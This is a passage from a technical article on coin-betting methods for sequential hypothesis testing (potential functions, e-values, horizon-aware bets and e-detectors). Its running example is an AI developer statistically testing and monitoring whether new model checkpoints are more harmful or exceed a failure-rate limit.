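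Small flat stakes cannot meet such a target. McMahan considers a standard learning method that keeps every stake below a cap. To guarantee that she never loses more than her starting wealth of 1, the bettor must set the cap at $1/\sqrt{T}$, so she can win at most $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds. Over 20 rounds, her wealth could never exceed about 5.5, so it could not reach a cutoff of 20.

His own target is $e^{\eta G}$ with $\eta = 1/\sqrt{T}$. To find the bets that reach it, start with the last round. Suppose the outcomes so far add up to $x$. The bettor needs $e^{\eta(x+1)}$ if the last outcome is +1 and $e^{\eta(x-1)}$ if it is −1. Her wealth $a$ before the round and her stake $w$ must therefore satisfy

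$$a + w = e^{\eta(x+1)}, \qquad a - w = e^{\eta(x-1)}.$$

Adding and subtracting these equations gives $a = e^{\eta x}\cosh\eta$ and $w = e^{\eta x}\sinh\eta$, where $\cosh\eta$ is half the sum of $e^{\eta}$ and $e^{-\eta}$, and $\sinh\eta$ is half their difference. In the last round she therefore stakes the share $w/a = \tanh\eta$ of her wealth. Before that round she needs $\cosh\eta$ times the target at the current sum. This factor is multiplied by another $\cosh\eta$ for each earlier round, so she needs $\cosh(\eta)^T$ at the start. The factor scales her stake and her wealth equally, so her share is the same in every round.

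If she starts with 1 instead, everything shrinks in proportion, and her final wealth satisfies

$$W_T \ge \frac{e^{\eta G}}{\cosh(\eta)^T}.$$

When every outcome is +1 or −1, the two sides are equal. To see that the bound also holds for outcomes in between, note that each round multiplies her wealth by $1 + g\tanh\eta$. The curve $e^{\eta g}$ bends upwards, so between −1 and 1 it lies below the straight line that joins its endpoints, which is $\cosh\eta + g\sinh\eta$. Dividing by $\cosh\eta$ gives

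$$1 + g\tanh\eta \ge \frac{e^{\eta g}}{\cosh\eta},$$

and multiplying over all rounds gives the bound. The argument uses no probabilities. It holds on every sequence of outcomes between −1 and 1, whether a random process or a hostile opponent produced it, and the order of the outcomes doesn't matter.

With $\eta = 1/\sqrt{T}$, the starting price of the target is $\cosh(1/\sqrt{T})^T$, which McMahan calls the value of the game. Since $\ln\cosh x$ is never above $x^2/2$ and is close to it for small $x$, the price never exceeds $\sqrt{e} \approx 1.65$ and approaches this bound as $T$ grows. For 20 rounds, the price is 1.64.

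She can't guarantee the target with less starting wealth. Suppose the opponent flips a fair coin between −1 and +1 in every round. Every bet then has zero expected profit, so her expected final wealth equals her starting wealth, while the expected value of the target is exactly $\cosh(\eta)^T$. If she starts with less, her wealth must fall short of the target on at least one sequence. McMahan also shows that for steeper targets, where a smaller power of $T$ replaces $\sqrt{T}$ in the exponent, the starting wealth she needs grows without limit as the game gets longer.

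The least favourable opponent thus behaves exactly like the null hypothesis at its boundary, where the new model is as harmful as the old one. The price of a target that rises with $G$, as this one does, is the target's expected value under fair coin flips, so the target is an e-value if its price is at most 1.

### Potential functions

The same reasoning works for other targets, and it long predates machine learning. Frongillo (2025), in *Minimax Duality in Game-Theoretic Probability*, illustrates it with a problem that Pascal and Fermat discussed in 1654: how to divide the prize when a contest ends early. Alexa has lost the first match of a best-of-three contest for $100. Her position will be worth $50 if she wins the next match, because the players will then be tied, and nothing if she loses. Pascal concluded that her position is now worth the average, $25. Fermat listed the four equally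 likely outcomes of two more matches, found that Alexa wins the prize in one of them, and also got $25.

Pascal's method is backward induction, and it defines a potential function. The potential $\Phi_t(x)$ is the wealth that the bettor needs after round $t$, when the outcomes so far sum to $x$, to be sure of meeting her target at the end. At the horizon it equals the target. Before that,

$$\Phi_{t-1}(x) = \frac{\Phi_t(x+1) + \Phi_t(x-1)}{2}, \qquad w_t = \frac{\Phi_t(x+1) - \Phi_t(x-1)}{2}.$$

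If her wealth equals the potential before a round, this stake makes it equal to the new potential after either outcome. As a share of her wealth, the stake is

$$\frac{\Phi_t(x+1) - \Phi_t(x-1)}{\Phi_t(x+1) + \Phi_t(x-1)},$$

which is also the rule in *Online Learning for Changing Environments using Coin Betting* (2017). With the exponential target, it comes to $\tanh\eta$ again.

She doesn't need a neat formula for the potential. With $\tau = T - t$ rounds left, it is the average of the target over all the ways in which $\tau$ coin flips can fall:

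$$\Phi_t(x) = \sum_{i=0}^{\tau} \binom{\tau}{i} 2^{-\tau}\, \Phi_T(x + 2i - \tau).$$

McMahan and Abernethy note that a computer can evaluate this sum quickly and that a normal approximation may be good enough when many rounds remain.

For graded scores, the target must also be convex, meaning that it bends upwards as $e^{\eta G}$ does, because the straight-line argument fails otherwise. If every outcome is exactly +1 or −1, any nonnegative target works.

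The method also needs a horizon set in advance, because it works backward from the end. Some potentials don't need one, such as $e^{x^2/(2t)}/\sqrt{t}$ in *Coin Betting and Parameter-Free Online Learning* (2016), but they are somewhat weaker at any particular end date.

### Freund's upper and lower potentials

The price is exact in the betting game because the bettor's stake has no effect on $G$. In a related game, the player's own choice changes the quantity that the potential tracks, and the result is no longer exact. Freund (2022), in *Optimal online Learning using potential functions*, studies a learner who spreads her weight over many possible actions. The opponent then gives each action a loss between −1 and 1. The learner's regret about an action is her total loss minus that action's total loss. She wants a low final score, which is the average of a target function over these regrets.

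Freund defines two potentials by backward induction. The lower potential is the score that the opponent can force by flipping a fair coin for each action, so it averages over steps of ±1. The upper potential is the score that the learner can guarantee. It averages over steps of ±2, because a regret changes by the difference between two losses, which can be 2 in a single round. With the exponential target, 20 rounds and $\eta = 1/\sqrt{20}$, the lower potential starts at 1.64 and the upper one at 6.9. The best possible strategy's score lies between the two, and Freund leaves open whether this version of the game has a matching pair of optimal strategies.

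He closes the gap by letting the opponent choose smaller steps. Time advances by the square of the step, and the learner's average loss in a round may not exceed that square. As the steps shrink, the two potentials converge to the same limit, the average of the target over a normal distribution whose variance is the time remaining. For any target whose first four derivatives are positive, the opponent does better with ever smaller steps, so the opponent's best strategy in the limit is Brownian motion, the continuous version of a coin-flip walk.

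A bettor in McMahan's game needs only the lower recursion, but Freund's result explains why the normal approximation works for so many targets. It also shows that time should be measured by the variance of the actual losses, as in his continuous version, so little time passes on an easy sequence, where the losses vary little.

### Twenty rounds

Suppose the developer has 20 prompts, and for each one the grader says which model's answer is more harmful. The outcome is +1, a success for the bettor, if the grader picks the new model's answer, and −1 otherwise. Under the null hypothesis, the probability of +1 on each comparison is at most one half. The bettor starts with wealth of 1 and raises the alarm if it reaches 20.

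With McMahan's $\eta = 1/\sqrt{20} \approx 0.224$, she stakes 22% of her wealth on each prompt. If 17 of the 20 prompts are successes, $G$ is 14 and her wealth is 13.9. With 18 successes, her wealth is 21.8, so she needs 18.

This choice of $\eta$ keeps the starting price low, but it isn't tuned to reaching 20. Since $\cosh\eta \le e^{\eta^2/2}$, her log wealth is at least $\eta G - T\eta^2/2$. This reaches $\ln 20$ when

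$$G = \frac{\ln 20}{\eta} + \frac{T\eta}{2},$$

and the right-hand side is smallest when $\eta = \sqrt{2\ln 20/T}$, which is about 0.547 here. She then stakes 50% of her wealth each time and needs 16 successes at round 20. With 15, she would have 13.7.

She can do better still by targeting the alarm itself, with a payoff of 20 if there are at least 15 successes and nothing otherwise. The probability of 15 or more successes in 20 fair flips is $21{,}700/2^{20} \approx 0.0207$, so the starting price is $20 \times 0.0207 \approx 0.41$, which she can easily afford. The same payoff for 14 or more successes would cost 1.15, more than she has. The lowest threshold she can afford is therefore 15, the same as in the exact binomial test at the 5% level.

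| Strategy | Share of wealth staked | Successes needed at round 20 | Chance of an alarm if each comparison is a fair flip | Chance of an alarm if each comparison is a success 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\eta = 1/\sqrt{T}$ | 22% | 18 | 0.02% | 9% |
| $\eta = \sqrt{2\ln 20/T}$ | 50% | 16 | 2.1% | 53% |
| Binomial target | Varies | 15 | 2.1% | 62% |

The last two columns count an alarm at any point in the 20 rounds, since a bettor who has crossed 20 can stop.

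The binomial strategy stakes 54% of its wealth on the first prompt, about 10% after twelve straight successes, when it is almost certain to reach its target, and everything if it is one success short with one prompt left. On average it raises the alarm more often by the end, but it can be slow when the evidence is overwhelming. Eight straight successes take the 50% bettor's wealth past 20, but they take the binomial strategy's only to 7.7, and it cannot reach 20 before the 15th prompt. If the new model's answer is the worse one 90% of the time, the 50% bettor raises the alarm by the 11th prompt in 71% of runs. A developer who wants to halt a dangerous training run quickly may prefer the 50% bettor, even though it is slightly less likely to raise an alarm by the end.

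The binomial target also has the weakness described above, because it is a step rather than a convex curve. Suppose the grader may also declare a tie, with outcome 0. After 14 successes and 4 failures in 18 prompts, the sum is 10 and the wealth is 15. If the last two prompts are ties, the final sum is 10, the same as for 15 successes in 20, but the wealth stays at 15. The exponential strategies keep their bound for graded scores, but the binomial strategy does not.

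### Planning for a fixed number of prompts

The binomial strategy is an example of a general construction from *Anytime Validity is Free* (Koning and van Meer, 2025), which applies to any valid test that uses $N$ observations. After each observation, the construction calculates the probability, under the null hypothesis and given the results so far, that the test will reject at the end. This running probability is an anytime-valid test, and after $N$ observations it agrees with the original. Dividing it by the error rate $\alpha$ gives the wealth of a bettor who aims to have $1/\alpha$ whenever the test rejects.

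One example shows how much power a conventional betting strategy can lose by ignoring the planned number of observations. With 100 normally distributed observations whose true mean is 0.3 standard deviations above the null, the ordinary one-sided test rejects 91% of the time. The usual sequential test, Wald's probability ratio, rejects 79% of the time, even though the bettor knows the true mean. If she has to estimate the mean as she goes, it rejects 47% of the time. The sequential test built from the ordinary test rejects 91% of the time by the last observation.

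"Free" here means that the developer loses no power at observation $N$. She usually has to wait until then for a result, though, because the running probability rarely reaches 1 earlier. In Koning and van Meer's plotted example, it passes 0.999 after about 77 observations but can't be exactly 1 until the 100th, since one extreme value could still reverse the result. If she instead stops as soon as it exceeds some level $\gamma$, her error bound is $\alpha/\gamma$, which is 5.3% for $\alpha$ = 5% and $\gamma = 0.95$.

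By the same result, the bettor can use the 0.59 left over from the binomial strategy to buy a payoff of 15.9 if there are exactly 14 successes. In that case she ends the 20 rounds below the cutoff, but she can test one more prompt and stake 4.2, and another success takes her past 20. In Koning and van Meer's terms, she has a test result of 0.79, which serves as the error rate for the next test. A conventional test would record 14 successes as a failure to reject and leave nothing to carry forward.

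Exact formulas of this kind are harder to find for graded scores. Voráček and Orabona (2025), in *STaR-Bets*, instead recalculate the stake after every round from the number of rounds left and the factor by which the wealth must still grow. As in the binomial strategy, the bettor stakes more after falling behind and less when close to the target wealth. They also adapt the stake to the variance of the outcomes. They prove that, for large samples, their scheme without the recalculation gives confidence intervals about as narrow as the best fixed-sample ones. *Learning to Bet for Horizon-Aware Anytime-Valid Testing* (2026) treats the choice of stakes as a control problem, aiming to maximise the probability of rejecting before the horizon, and trains a neural network to choose them.

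### What each guarantee assumes

Two different promises are at work in these examples, and it is easy to credit one with the strength of the other.

The wealth guarantee $W_T \ge e^{\eta G}/\cosh(\eta)^T$ holds whenever every outcome lies between −1 and 1 and the bettor stakes a share $\tanh\eta$ of her wealth each time. The outcomes may depend on one another, drift over time or be chosen by an opponent who knows her strategy.

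If the null hypothesis is true, her wealth reaches 20 with probability at most 5%. This false-alarm guarantee comes from Ville's inequality and requires every bet to be fair or unfavourable given the past, which boundedness alone doesn't ensure. Suppose the new model is no more harmful than the old one but writes longer answers, and the grader tends to mark longer answers as worse, so he picks the new model's answer 60% of the time. The wealth guarantee still holds, but the binomial strategy raises an alarm in 12.6% of runs, and each is a false alarm about harmfulness.

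These strategies protect the developer against an unlucky order of outcomes, but neither guarantee ensures that she detects a dangerous model. The wealth guarantee ensures a large sum only if $G$ is large, and $G$ may be small. If the new model's answer is worse 55% of the time, the binomial strategy raises an alarm in only about 6% of runs. Rare failures are even harder to detect. Suppose the new model gives a harmful answer to one prompt in a hundred, and the two models score the same in every other case. In 20 prompts, there is an 82% chance that every outcome is zero and her wealth stays at 1.

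### The worst-case growth rate

There is a second minimax criterion in this literature, with a less powerful opponent. In Grünwald, de Heide and Koolen (2024), in *Safe Testing*, the opponent chooses the true probability distribution from those that the alternative hypothesis allows, and chance then produces the outcomes. The statistician picks the e-value $E$ that maximises the expected logarithm of her wealth under the least favourable choice:

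$$\max_{E}\ \min_{Q \in H_1}\ \mathbb{E}_Q[\log E].$$

The solution is called GROW, for growth-rate optimal in the worst case. The objective uses a logarithm because a bettor who reinvests her winnings multiplies her wealth by some factor in each round, so her wealth in the long run depends on the average logarithm of those factors.

For many one-parameter problems, the developer only needs to name the smallest effect worth detecting. The e-value is then the probability of the data at that effect divided by their probability at the edge of the null hypothesis. In the grading example, suppose she wants to detect models whose answers are the worse ones at least 75% of the time. A success multiplies her wealth by $0.75/0.5 = 1.5$ and a failure by $0.25/0.5 = 0.5$, so she stakes half her wealth every time. If the true rate is exactly 75%, she needs between 23 and 26 prompts on average to reach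 a wealth of 20. At any higher rate, her wealth grows faster.

This is almost exactly the stake we got by tuning $\eta$ for 20 rounds and a cutoff of 20. The two approaches are linked because staking a share $\lambda$ of one's wealth on an even bet gives the best growth when the success rate is $(1+\lambda)/2$. McMahan's 22% stake is therefore best for a success rate of 61%. By choosing a horizon and a cutoff, the developer also implicitly chooses an effect size. With 1,000 prompts instead of 20, the tuned stake falls to about 8%, which is best for a success rate of 54%.

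If the bettor can't name a smallest effect, GROW gives her no useful strategy. The opponent can choose a rate barely above 50%, at which nearly every bet loses money in the long run, so her best worst-case strategy is never to bet, which keeps her wealth at 1. For this case, Grünwald and colleagues propose a relative version, REGROW, which minimises the largest shortfall between her growth and that of a bettor who knows the true rate. For a single unknown rate, the shortfall in log wealth is about half the logarithm of the number of observations.

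For coin flips, the large-sample solution is close to a strategy of Krichevsky and Trofimov, which spreads the starting money over all possible rates with extra weight near 0 and 1. In the 20-prompt example, this strategy needs 17 successes, one more than the tuned 50% stake and one fewer than McMahan's strategy. The bettor doesn't need to know the horizon or the effect size. Because the strategy bets in both directions, an alarm could mean that the new model is safer, so the developer would have to check the direction of the change.

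### What duality adds

In the betting game, Pascal's and Fermat's ways of pricing a target gave the same answer. The amount a bettor needs to guarantee the target on every sequence equals the target's highest expected value under any distribution that makes her bets fair. Frongillo asks how generally this holds, treating it as a minimax theorem about a game between Gambler, who chooses a betting strategy, and World, who chooses the outcomes. Gambler always needs at least as much money when she must commit first as when World must first reveal the probabilities, and duality means that the two amounts are equal.

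He proves duality for games with a finite number of rounds, under technical conditions on the bets and the targets. For testing, this gives a version of Ville's theorem that covers many distributions at once. Suppose an alarm event has probability at most $p$ under every distribution in the null hypothesis. Then for any amount below $1/p$, there is a single betting strategy that starts with 1 and reaches that amount whenever the event happens. This holds for every sequence in the event, without assuming that a random process generated the data. Koning and van Meer's construction does not always provide such a strategy, because when the null contains many distributions, it takes the lowest of many running tests, which need not be the wealth of any single bettor.

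The result applies only if the null hypothesis includes every distribution that makes the bets unprofitable. In particular, World must be able to follow one allowed distribution for a while and then switch to another. The hypothesis that the chance of failure never exceeds 1%, given the past, allows such switches, but the hypothesis that the failure rate is an unknown constant rules out switching from one rate to another. A developer who tests whether a model's behaviour has stayed constant therefore can't count on duality to supply a betting strategy.

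The proof is also nonconstructive, so it shows that a strategy exists but doesn't give the stakes. She would still need backward induction or a numerical method to find them. The case of infinitely many rounds remains open, and Frongillo labels the manuscript a work in progress in which "mistakes are likely". The earlier results in this section don't depend on the manuscript.

### When past evaluations are informative

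A developer who has tested ten earlier checkpoints knows a good deal about how the next one is likely to fail. Planning for the worst sequence of outcomes seems to discard this knowledge, and McMahan and Abernethy themselves call the worst-case model of performance "very pessimistic".

How much she loses depends on which strategy she would otherwise use. Suppose the earlier checkpoints suggest that an unsafe model will give the worse answer 90% of the time. The best stake is then 80% of her wealth, and if the 90% rate is right, she needs between 8 and 10 prompts on average for her wealth to reach 20. She needs between 10 and 12 prompts with the 50% stake, and about 20 prompts with McMahan's 22% stake. The objection is therefore strong against the 22% stake but weak against a stake tuned to the cutoff or to a smallest relevant effect. If the rate is actually 70%, the 80% stake tends to lose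 money, while the 50% stake still gains.

She can also use the history without weakening the false-alarm guarantee, since e-values may draw on prior beliefs or earlier data, as Grünwald and colleagues stress. A confident developer needs less evidence under Kaur's cost-based cutoff, but with betting, confidence changes the size of the bets and the cutoff stays at 20.

She can also combine the two approaches. If she puts half her money on the 80% stake and half on the 50% stake, six straight successes bring the total to 22.7, so she reaches the threshold as soon as she would with the 80% stake alone. If the history misleads her, she still has the second account, though it started with only half her money. This is the method of mixtures again, with one component reserved for when the past is a poor guide. That is a realistic case for AI developers, since a new training method can change how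 a model fails.

In a clearance test, the assumed range of outcomes is a more serious source of excess caution. With a 1% limit, the outcome $0.01 - X$ is either 0.01 or −0.99. A developer who treats it as an arbitrary number between −1 and 1 prepares for gains as large as her losses, though she can gain only 0.01 per prompt. Even on a clean run, the exponential bound would guarantee her a wealth of 20 only after 59,915 prompts, while the exact test needs 299.

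McMahan and Abernethy note that their analysis extends to lopsided ranges. The worst opponent then flips a biased coin that produces a failure 1% of the time, so each step of the backward induction weights a pass by 0.99 and a failure by 0.01. Setting a target of 20 for no failures in 299 prompts gives the all-or-nothing bet from the hand-worked example. If the target is instead 20 for at most one failure in 473 prompts, the bettor still has money after one failure, but after 299 clean prompts she has only 9.6 instead of 20. Past evaluations can help in choosing between the two plans. If earlier safe models failed on about one prompt in a thousand, the longer plan is more likely to clear the next such model. The 5% bound on false clearances holds under either plan.

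## Unknown end dates and danger that appears late

The binomial strategy from the 20-prompt example assumes that the developer will run exactly 20 prompts. But she may have to stop after 12 because the release date is moved up, or she may decide to run more after an ambiguous result. The model may also behave safely for a long stretch and become dangerous only later, when she has already lost most of her money.

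### Stopping early and running over

A fixed-sample test remains valid if testing stops early for a reason unrelated to the results. If the grading budget runs out at prompt 12, the developer can apply the 5% test for 12 prompts, which raises an alarm at 10 successes (prompts on which the new model's answer is the more harmful one). The error bound fails when the results influence when she stops. Suppose that after every prompt she applies the 5% test for the number of prompts so far, and raises the alarm as soon as one of these tests rejects. If every comparison is a fair coin flip, her chance of a false alarm is 9.9% by prompt 20 and approaches 100% if she never stops.

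An e-process keeps its 5% bound in all these cases, but it can lose power. The binomial strategy pays 20 if there are at least 15 successes in 20 prompts. After 10 successes in 12 prompts, the bettor needs at least five more from the last eight, which has a 36% chance under fair coin flips. Her wealth is therefore 7.3. If the evaluation stops there, she raises no alarm, although a fixed-sample test for 12 prompts would have.

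The developer can still report the 7.3 as moderate evidence against safety. She can also carry it into a later evaluation, where it has to grow by a factor of 2.75 to reach the cutoff. *How e-values generalize hypothesis testing* (2024) points out that an anytime-valid test only switches from no rejection to rejection, while an e-process shows how the evidence builds up before the switch.

If she learns the new date in time, she can change her plan. Suppose she learns at prompt 12 that only two prompts remain. A bet that pays 20 if both are successes costs 5, which she can afford. Under the old plan, two more successes would have brought her only to 13.1. The switch is valid as long as the news about the schedule carries no information about future outcomes.

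Extensions are harder to handle. With 14 successes at prompt 20, the binomial bet pays nothing. If she staked all her money on it, no later evidence can raise an alarm, even if the next hundred answers are all harmful. In the original example she had 0.59 left, so she could start again, but that sum would have to grow 34-fold instead of 20-fold to raise an alarm.

### The cost of a wrong horizon

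A bettor who stakes a constant share of her wealth makes a milder mistake when she gets the date wrong. The bound that served to tune her stake also measures the cost. If the first $t$ outcomes sum to $S$, her wealth is at least

$$M_t = e^{\eta S - \eta^2 t/2},$$

which reaches $1/\alpha$ when $S$ reaches the boundary $\ln(1/\alpha)/\eta + \eta t/2$. If she tunes $\eta$ to a horizon $T$, so that $\eta = \sqrt{2\ln(1/\alpha)/T}$, but the evaluation ends at $kT$, the sum she needs is $(1+k)\sqrt{T\ln(1/\alpha)/2}$. With the right horizon it would have been $2\sqrt{k}\sqrt{T\ln(1/\alpha)/2}$. The boundary is therefore too wide by the factor

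$$\frac{1+k}{2\sqrt{k}}.$$

The factor is the same for $k$ and $1/k$, so running over by some multiple widens the boundary as much as stopping short by the same multiple. An error of a factor of two widens it by only 6%, a factor of four by 25%, and a factor of ten by 74%. For example, a developer who tunes the boundary for 200 prompts but has to stop at 20 can raise an alarm only if all 20 are successes. If the boundary had been tuned for 20 prompts, 16 successes would have been enough.

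### Splitting the money

She can avoid choosing a single horizon by splitting her starting money among accounts with different bet sizes and adding up the results. This is the method of mixtures again. With $K$ equal accounts, her total is always at least $1/K$ of what the best account would have made with all the money. In the worst case, one account has to grow to $20K$ times its starting share.

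This widens the boundary only slightly because the boundary depends on the square root of a logarithm. With one account tuned to 20 prompts and another to 200, the boundary at either point is at most 12% wider than the best one. At 63 prompts, halfway between them on a logarithmic scale, it is about 17% wider.

| Bet | Successes needed at prompt 20 | Successes needed at prompt 200 |
|---|---|---|
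| Tuned to 20 prompts | 16 | 131 |
| Tuned to 200 prompts | 20 | 118 |
| Half the money on each | 16 | 120 |
| Krichevsky–Trofimov mixture over all rates | 17 | 125 |

At prompt 20, the two accounts need no more successes than the bet tuned to 20. At prompt 200, they need only two more than the bet tuned to 200. The Krichevsky–Trofimov strategy needs a few more, but it doesn't require a list of horizons.

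Another remedy is to restart with doubled horizons. The bettor tunes her bets for the first 20 prompts, retunes for the next 40, then for the next 80, and so on. If she carries her wealth forward and the success rate is steady, she needs a rate of 62.4% to reach the cutoff at prompt 140, compared with 60.3% if she had known from the start that the test would end there.

Carrying wealth forward is risky because an uneventful phase loses most of it. If successes and failures balance out, each phase multiplies her wealth by 1/20, so after two phases (60 prompts) she has 1/400 left. To prevent this, she can set aside half her money for the first phase, a quarter for the second, an eighth for the third and so on. Each account is then intact when its phase begins, but it uses only the evidence from that phase. The third account has to grow 160-fold in 80 prompts, which requires a success rate of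 about 68%. For a steady success rate the mixture is clearly better, since every account in it uses all the evidence.

### Bets that use a known deadline

When the deadline is firm, the bettor can do better by planning for it. In *Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing*, Clerico, Wegel and colleagues (2026) assign a reward to each possible alarm time and look for the bets that maximise the expected reward if the model is dangerous. With a firm deadline, an alarm earns 1 before the deadline and nothing after it. For a single null distribution and a single alternative, they prove that no e-process is more likely to raise an alarm by the deadline than the best fixed-sample test.

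Their optimal process is the running probability of rejection from Koning and van Meer's construction, divided by its starting value instead of by $\alpha$. This improves the binomial strategy by having the bettor stake her whole unit. For 15 or more successes in 20, the starting probability is 0.0207, so her payoff is 48 instead of 20. Her wealth then passes 20 as soon as the successes lead the failures by nine, which can happen as early as prompt 9. (With 10 successes in 12, a lead of eight, she has 17.6.) Her false alarm rate is 4.1%, and if the new model's answer is worse 75% of the time, she raises the alarm in 69% of runs instead of 62%. The original binomial strategy was slow largely because it left money unstaked.

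The theoretical maximum in this example is 75%. To reach it, the test must also reject for about four fifths of the orders in which 14 successes can occur. A developer might find it hard to defend a rule that halts a release for one order of the same results and not for another.

In the notation of the 20-prompt example, the simplest of the recalculated bets in *STaR-Bets* sets

$$\eta = \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(20/W)}{r}}$$

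before every prompt, where $W$ is the current wealth and $r$ the number of prompts left. This is the value that minimises the sum she still needs. After each prompt she tunes $\eta$ again, and the total she needs can only fall or stay the same. Voráček and Orabona therefore prove that on any sequence of outcomes where the constant bet rejects, the recalculated one does too. They leave open how much it gains.

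In their simulation with a 90% success rate, the recalculated bets almost always ended with wealth at either the cutoff or nothing, as an efficient strategy for a fixed deadline should. In a run that tested a rate of 85%, one of the constant bets reached the required wealth and then lost it by continuing to bet. In further simulations, each repeated 1,000 times, the method generally gave tighter intervals than the strongest earlier betting method. But a bettor who ends with nothing is at a disadvantage if somebody then extends the evaluation.

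The usual benchmark for such methods is the Kelly bet, the stake that maximizes expected growth in log wealth. *Learning to Bet for Horizon-Aware Anytime-Valid Testing* shows when a deadline makes it a poor choice. Suppose a bettor has wealth 1 and must reach wealth 20 within the 20 remaining prompts, and the true success rate is 60%. If she makes the Kelly bet, staking 20% of her wealth on each prompt, she reaches 20 with probability 0.00086. Staking 75% raises the probability to 0.13, although her wealth would shrink in the long run. The highest probability any strategy could achieve is about 0.22, by the theorem of Clerico and colleagues.

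A bettor who is ahead of schedule should bet less than the Kelly amount. In the paper's example, the success rate is 99%, the null rate is 20%, and a bettor with wealth of about 0.37 has five rounds left to reach 20. She reaches it with probability 0.970 if she bets the Kelly amount, and 0.999 if she bets three quarters of it, because she can then still reach 20 after a single failure. The researchers prove that when a bettor is on schedule with many rounds left, straying far from Kelly too often lowers the chance of an alarm.

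These rules require the true success rate, which the bettor doesn't know. The researchers therefore trained a neural network on about half a million simulated tests to choose the size of each bet. Before each observation, it picks half the estimated Kelly bet, the full Kelly bet, or the maximum bet. They tried the network without retraining on three sets of DNA measurements and three of daily humidity, with a deadline of 100 observations and 5,000 trials for each set. Its rejection rate at the deadline was the highest in five of the six cases and close to the highest in the sixth. False alarms stayed within the 5% bound, which holds however the network was trained, as long as each bet uses only past data.

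This is good evidence of power for independent observations, since the researchers drew each one at random from the recorded data. They did not test series in which one day's humidity affects the next day's. A developer who wants outsiders to check her alarm rule may also prefer a formula to a network. A simpler alternative in the paper splits the money among six schedules, each of which makes the maximum bet more often as the deadline approaches. Its wealth is at least one sixth of what the best of the six schedules would have reached with all the money.

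A developer who doesn't know the end date may still have some idea of the risk that each prompt will be the last. Clerico and colleagues also study a reward that decays as $e^{-t/T}$, which is the probability that an evaluation is still running at prompt $t$ if the risk of cancellation is the same after every prompt. The bettor is therefore maximising her chance of an alarm before cancellation. With $T = 20$, the risk is about 5% per prompt.

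They derive a constant stake that is nearly optimal when the cutoff is large. For a success rate of 75% and $T = 20$, the stake is 65% of her wealth instead of the Kelly stake of 50%, and six straight successes raise the alarm instead of eight. In their simulations of a similar problem, this stake came close to the best policy a computer could find.

This haste may reduce power if the evaluation continues after all. In this example, once the risk of cancellation exceeds about 12% per prompt, the recommended stake is so large that her wealth tends to shrink, and she may never raise the alarm about a dangerous model. The method also requires her to specify a single alternative, and the researchers leave testing against a range of alternatives to future work.

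### A long safe stretch

So far the success rate has been constant. Now suppose the developer carries one running wealth from checkpoint to checkpoint to test whether every model stays within the 1% limit. She multiplies her wealth by 0.9 for each pass and by 10.9 for each failure, which is a fair bet at a failure rate of exactly 1%. Two failures in a row at the start would bring her wealth to about 119 and trigger the alarm.

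After 100 passes, the bettor's wealth has fallen to $0.9^{100} \approx 0.00003$ because she has been betting on a danger that had not yet arrived. Six failures in a row would then raise the alarm, and after 1,000 passes it would take 46. Failures that aren't consecutive can also raise it. If the failure rate jumps to 10% at the start, she raises the alarm after 21 to 37 prompts on average. If it jumps after 100 passes, she needs 94 to 111 more on average, and a dangerous model runs for all that time. The 5% bound on false alarms holds throughout.

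In a clearance test, a safe stretch before the danger appears counts in the model's favor. With the half bet from the hand-worked example, a model that passes its first 595 prompts is cleared, and it may become dangerous at the 596th. This would not count as a false clearance, because the null hypothesis was that the model's chance of failing was at least 1% on every prompt, including those 595. A clearance therefore doesn't cover later versions, and only continued monitoring can catch a later change.

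### Restarting the bet continually

If the developer knew when the danger would appear, she could start a fresh bet at that moment. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, propose starting one at every observation. Each new bet begins with 1 and uses only the outcomes from then on. The running sum of all these bets is an e-detector, and so is the largest of them at any time. If $L_n$ is the factor for prompt $n$, she can update either one without keeping the old bets:

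$$M_n^{\text{sum}} = L_n\,(M_{n-1}^{\text{sum}} + 1), \qquad M_n^{\text{max}} = L_n \max(M_{n-1}^{\text{max}}, 1).$$

These generalize two classical change-detection procedures, Shiryaev–Roberts and CUSUM. In the example, a long run of passes brings the sum to 9 and leaves it there, because $0.9 \times (9+1) = 9$. A failure then raises the sum to 109, and a second consecutive failure raises it to 1,199. This exceeds the cutoff of 1,000 and triggers the alarm, however long the run of passes was.

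The cutoff has a different meaning here. The bettor puts in a new unit of money at every prompt, so by prompt $n$ she has put in $n$ units. If the null hypothesis is true, she can't expect to get back more than she put in. For any rule that tells her when to stop, with $\tau$ the number of prompts by then,

$$\mathbb{E}[M_\tau] \le \mathbb{E}[\tau].$$

This is the defining property of an e-detector. If she stops when $M$ first reaches $1/\alpha$, the left side is at least $1/\alpha$, and so

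$$\mathbb{E}[\tau] \ge \frac{1}{\alpha}.$$

The average number of prompts before a false alarm, called the average run length, is therefore at least 1,000 for a cutoff of 1,000. Ville's inequality does not apply, because it covers a bettor who starts with one unit and never adds to it. When new money can be added without limit, a false alarm usually happens eventually. It is certain for a model that fails on exactly 1% of independent prompts, because two failures in a row will eventually occur.

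She can still bound the chance of a false alarm over a limited period. By the same argument, it is at most $n\alpha$ within the first $n$ prompts. Suppose she runs 100 prompts on a new checkpoint every two weeks, or 2,600 a year. With a cutoff of 1,000, false alarms come on average at least ten checkpoints apart if she restarts from zero after each one. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a year below 5%, she needs a cutoff of 52,000. Although this cutoff is 52 times higher, reaching it after a long safe stretch takes only four consecutive failures instead of two.

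Shin and colleagues also give a version that bounds the chance of ever raising a false alarm. In this version, the bets start with amounts that add up to at most 1, such as $1/(j(j+1))$ for the bet that starts at prompt $j$. The original cutoff of 20 again gives a 5% bound, even if monitoring never ends. Later bets start with less, so the detection delay grows with the logarithm of the time at which the danger appears. Similar weights can divide a total allowed error probability among an unknown number of evaluations.

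| Rule | Cutoff | Limit on false alarms | Consecutive failures needed at the start | After 100 passes | After 1,000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bet | 20 | 5% chance of ever having one | 2 | 6 | 46 |
| Restarts with shrinking amounts | 20 | 5% chance of ever having one | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| E-detector, sum | 1,000 | 1,000 prompts or more on average | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| E-detector, maximum | 1,000 | 1,000 prompts or more on average | 3 | 3 | 3 |

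For indefinite monitoring, where a false alarm means some extra testing, the average run length seems the more sensible guarantee. If the failure rate jumps to 10%, either e-detector raises the alarm within 65 prompts on average, no matter how late the jump comes. Where a false alarm would have serious consequences, the shrinking amounts are a reasonable compromise and clearly better than one bet. Shin and colleagues recommend the sum over the maximum because the sum never raises the alarm later than the maximum does with the same cutoff. The maximum could use a lower cutoff, but finding one requires a good model of safe outcomes.

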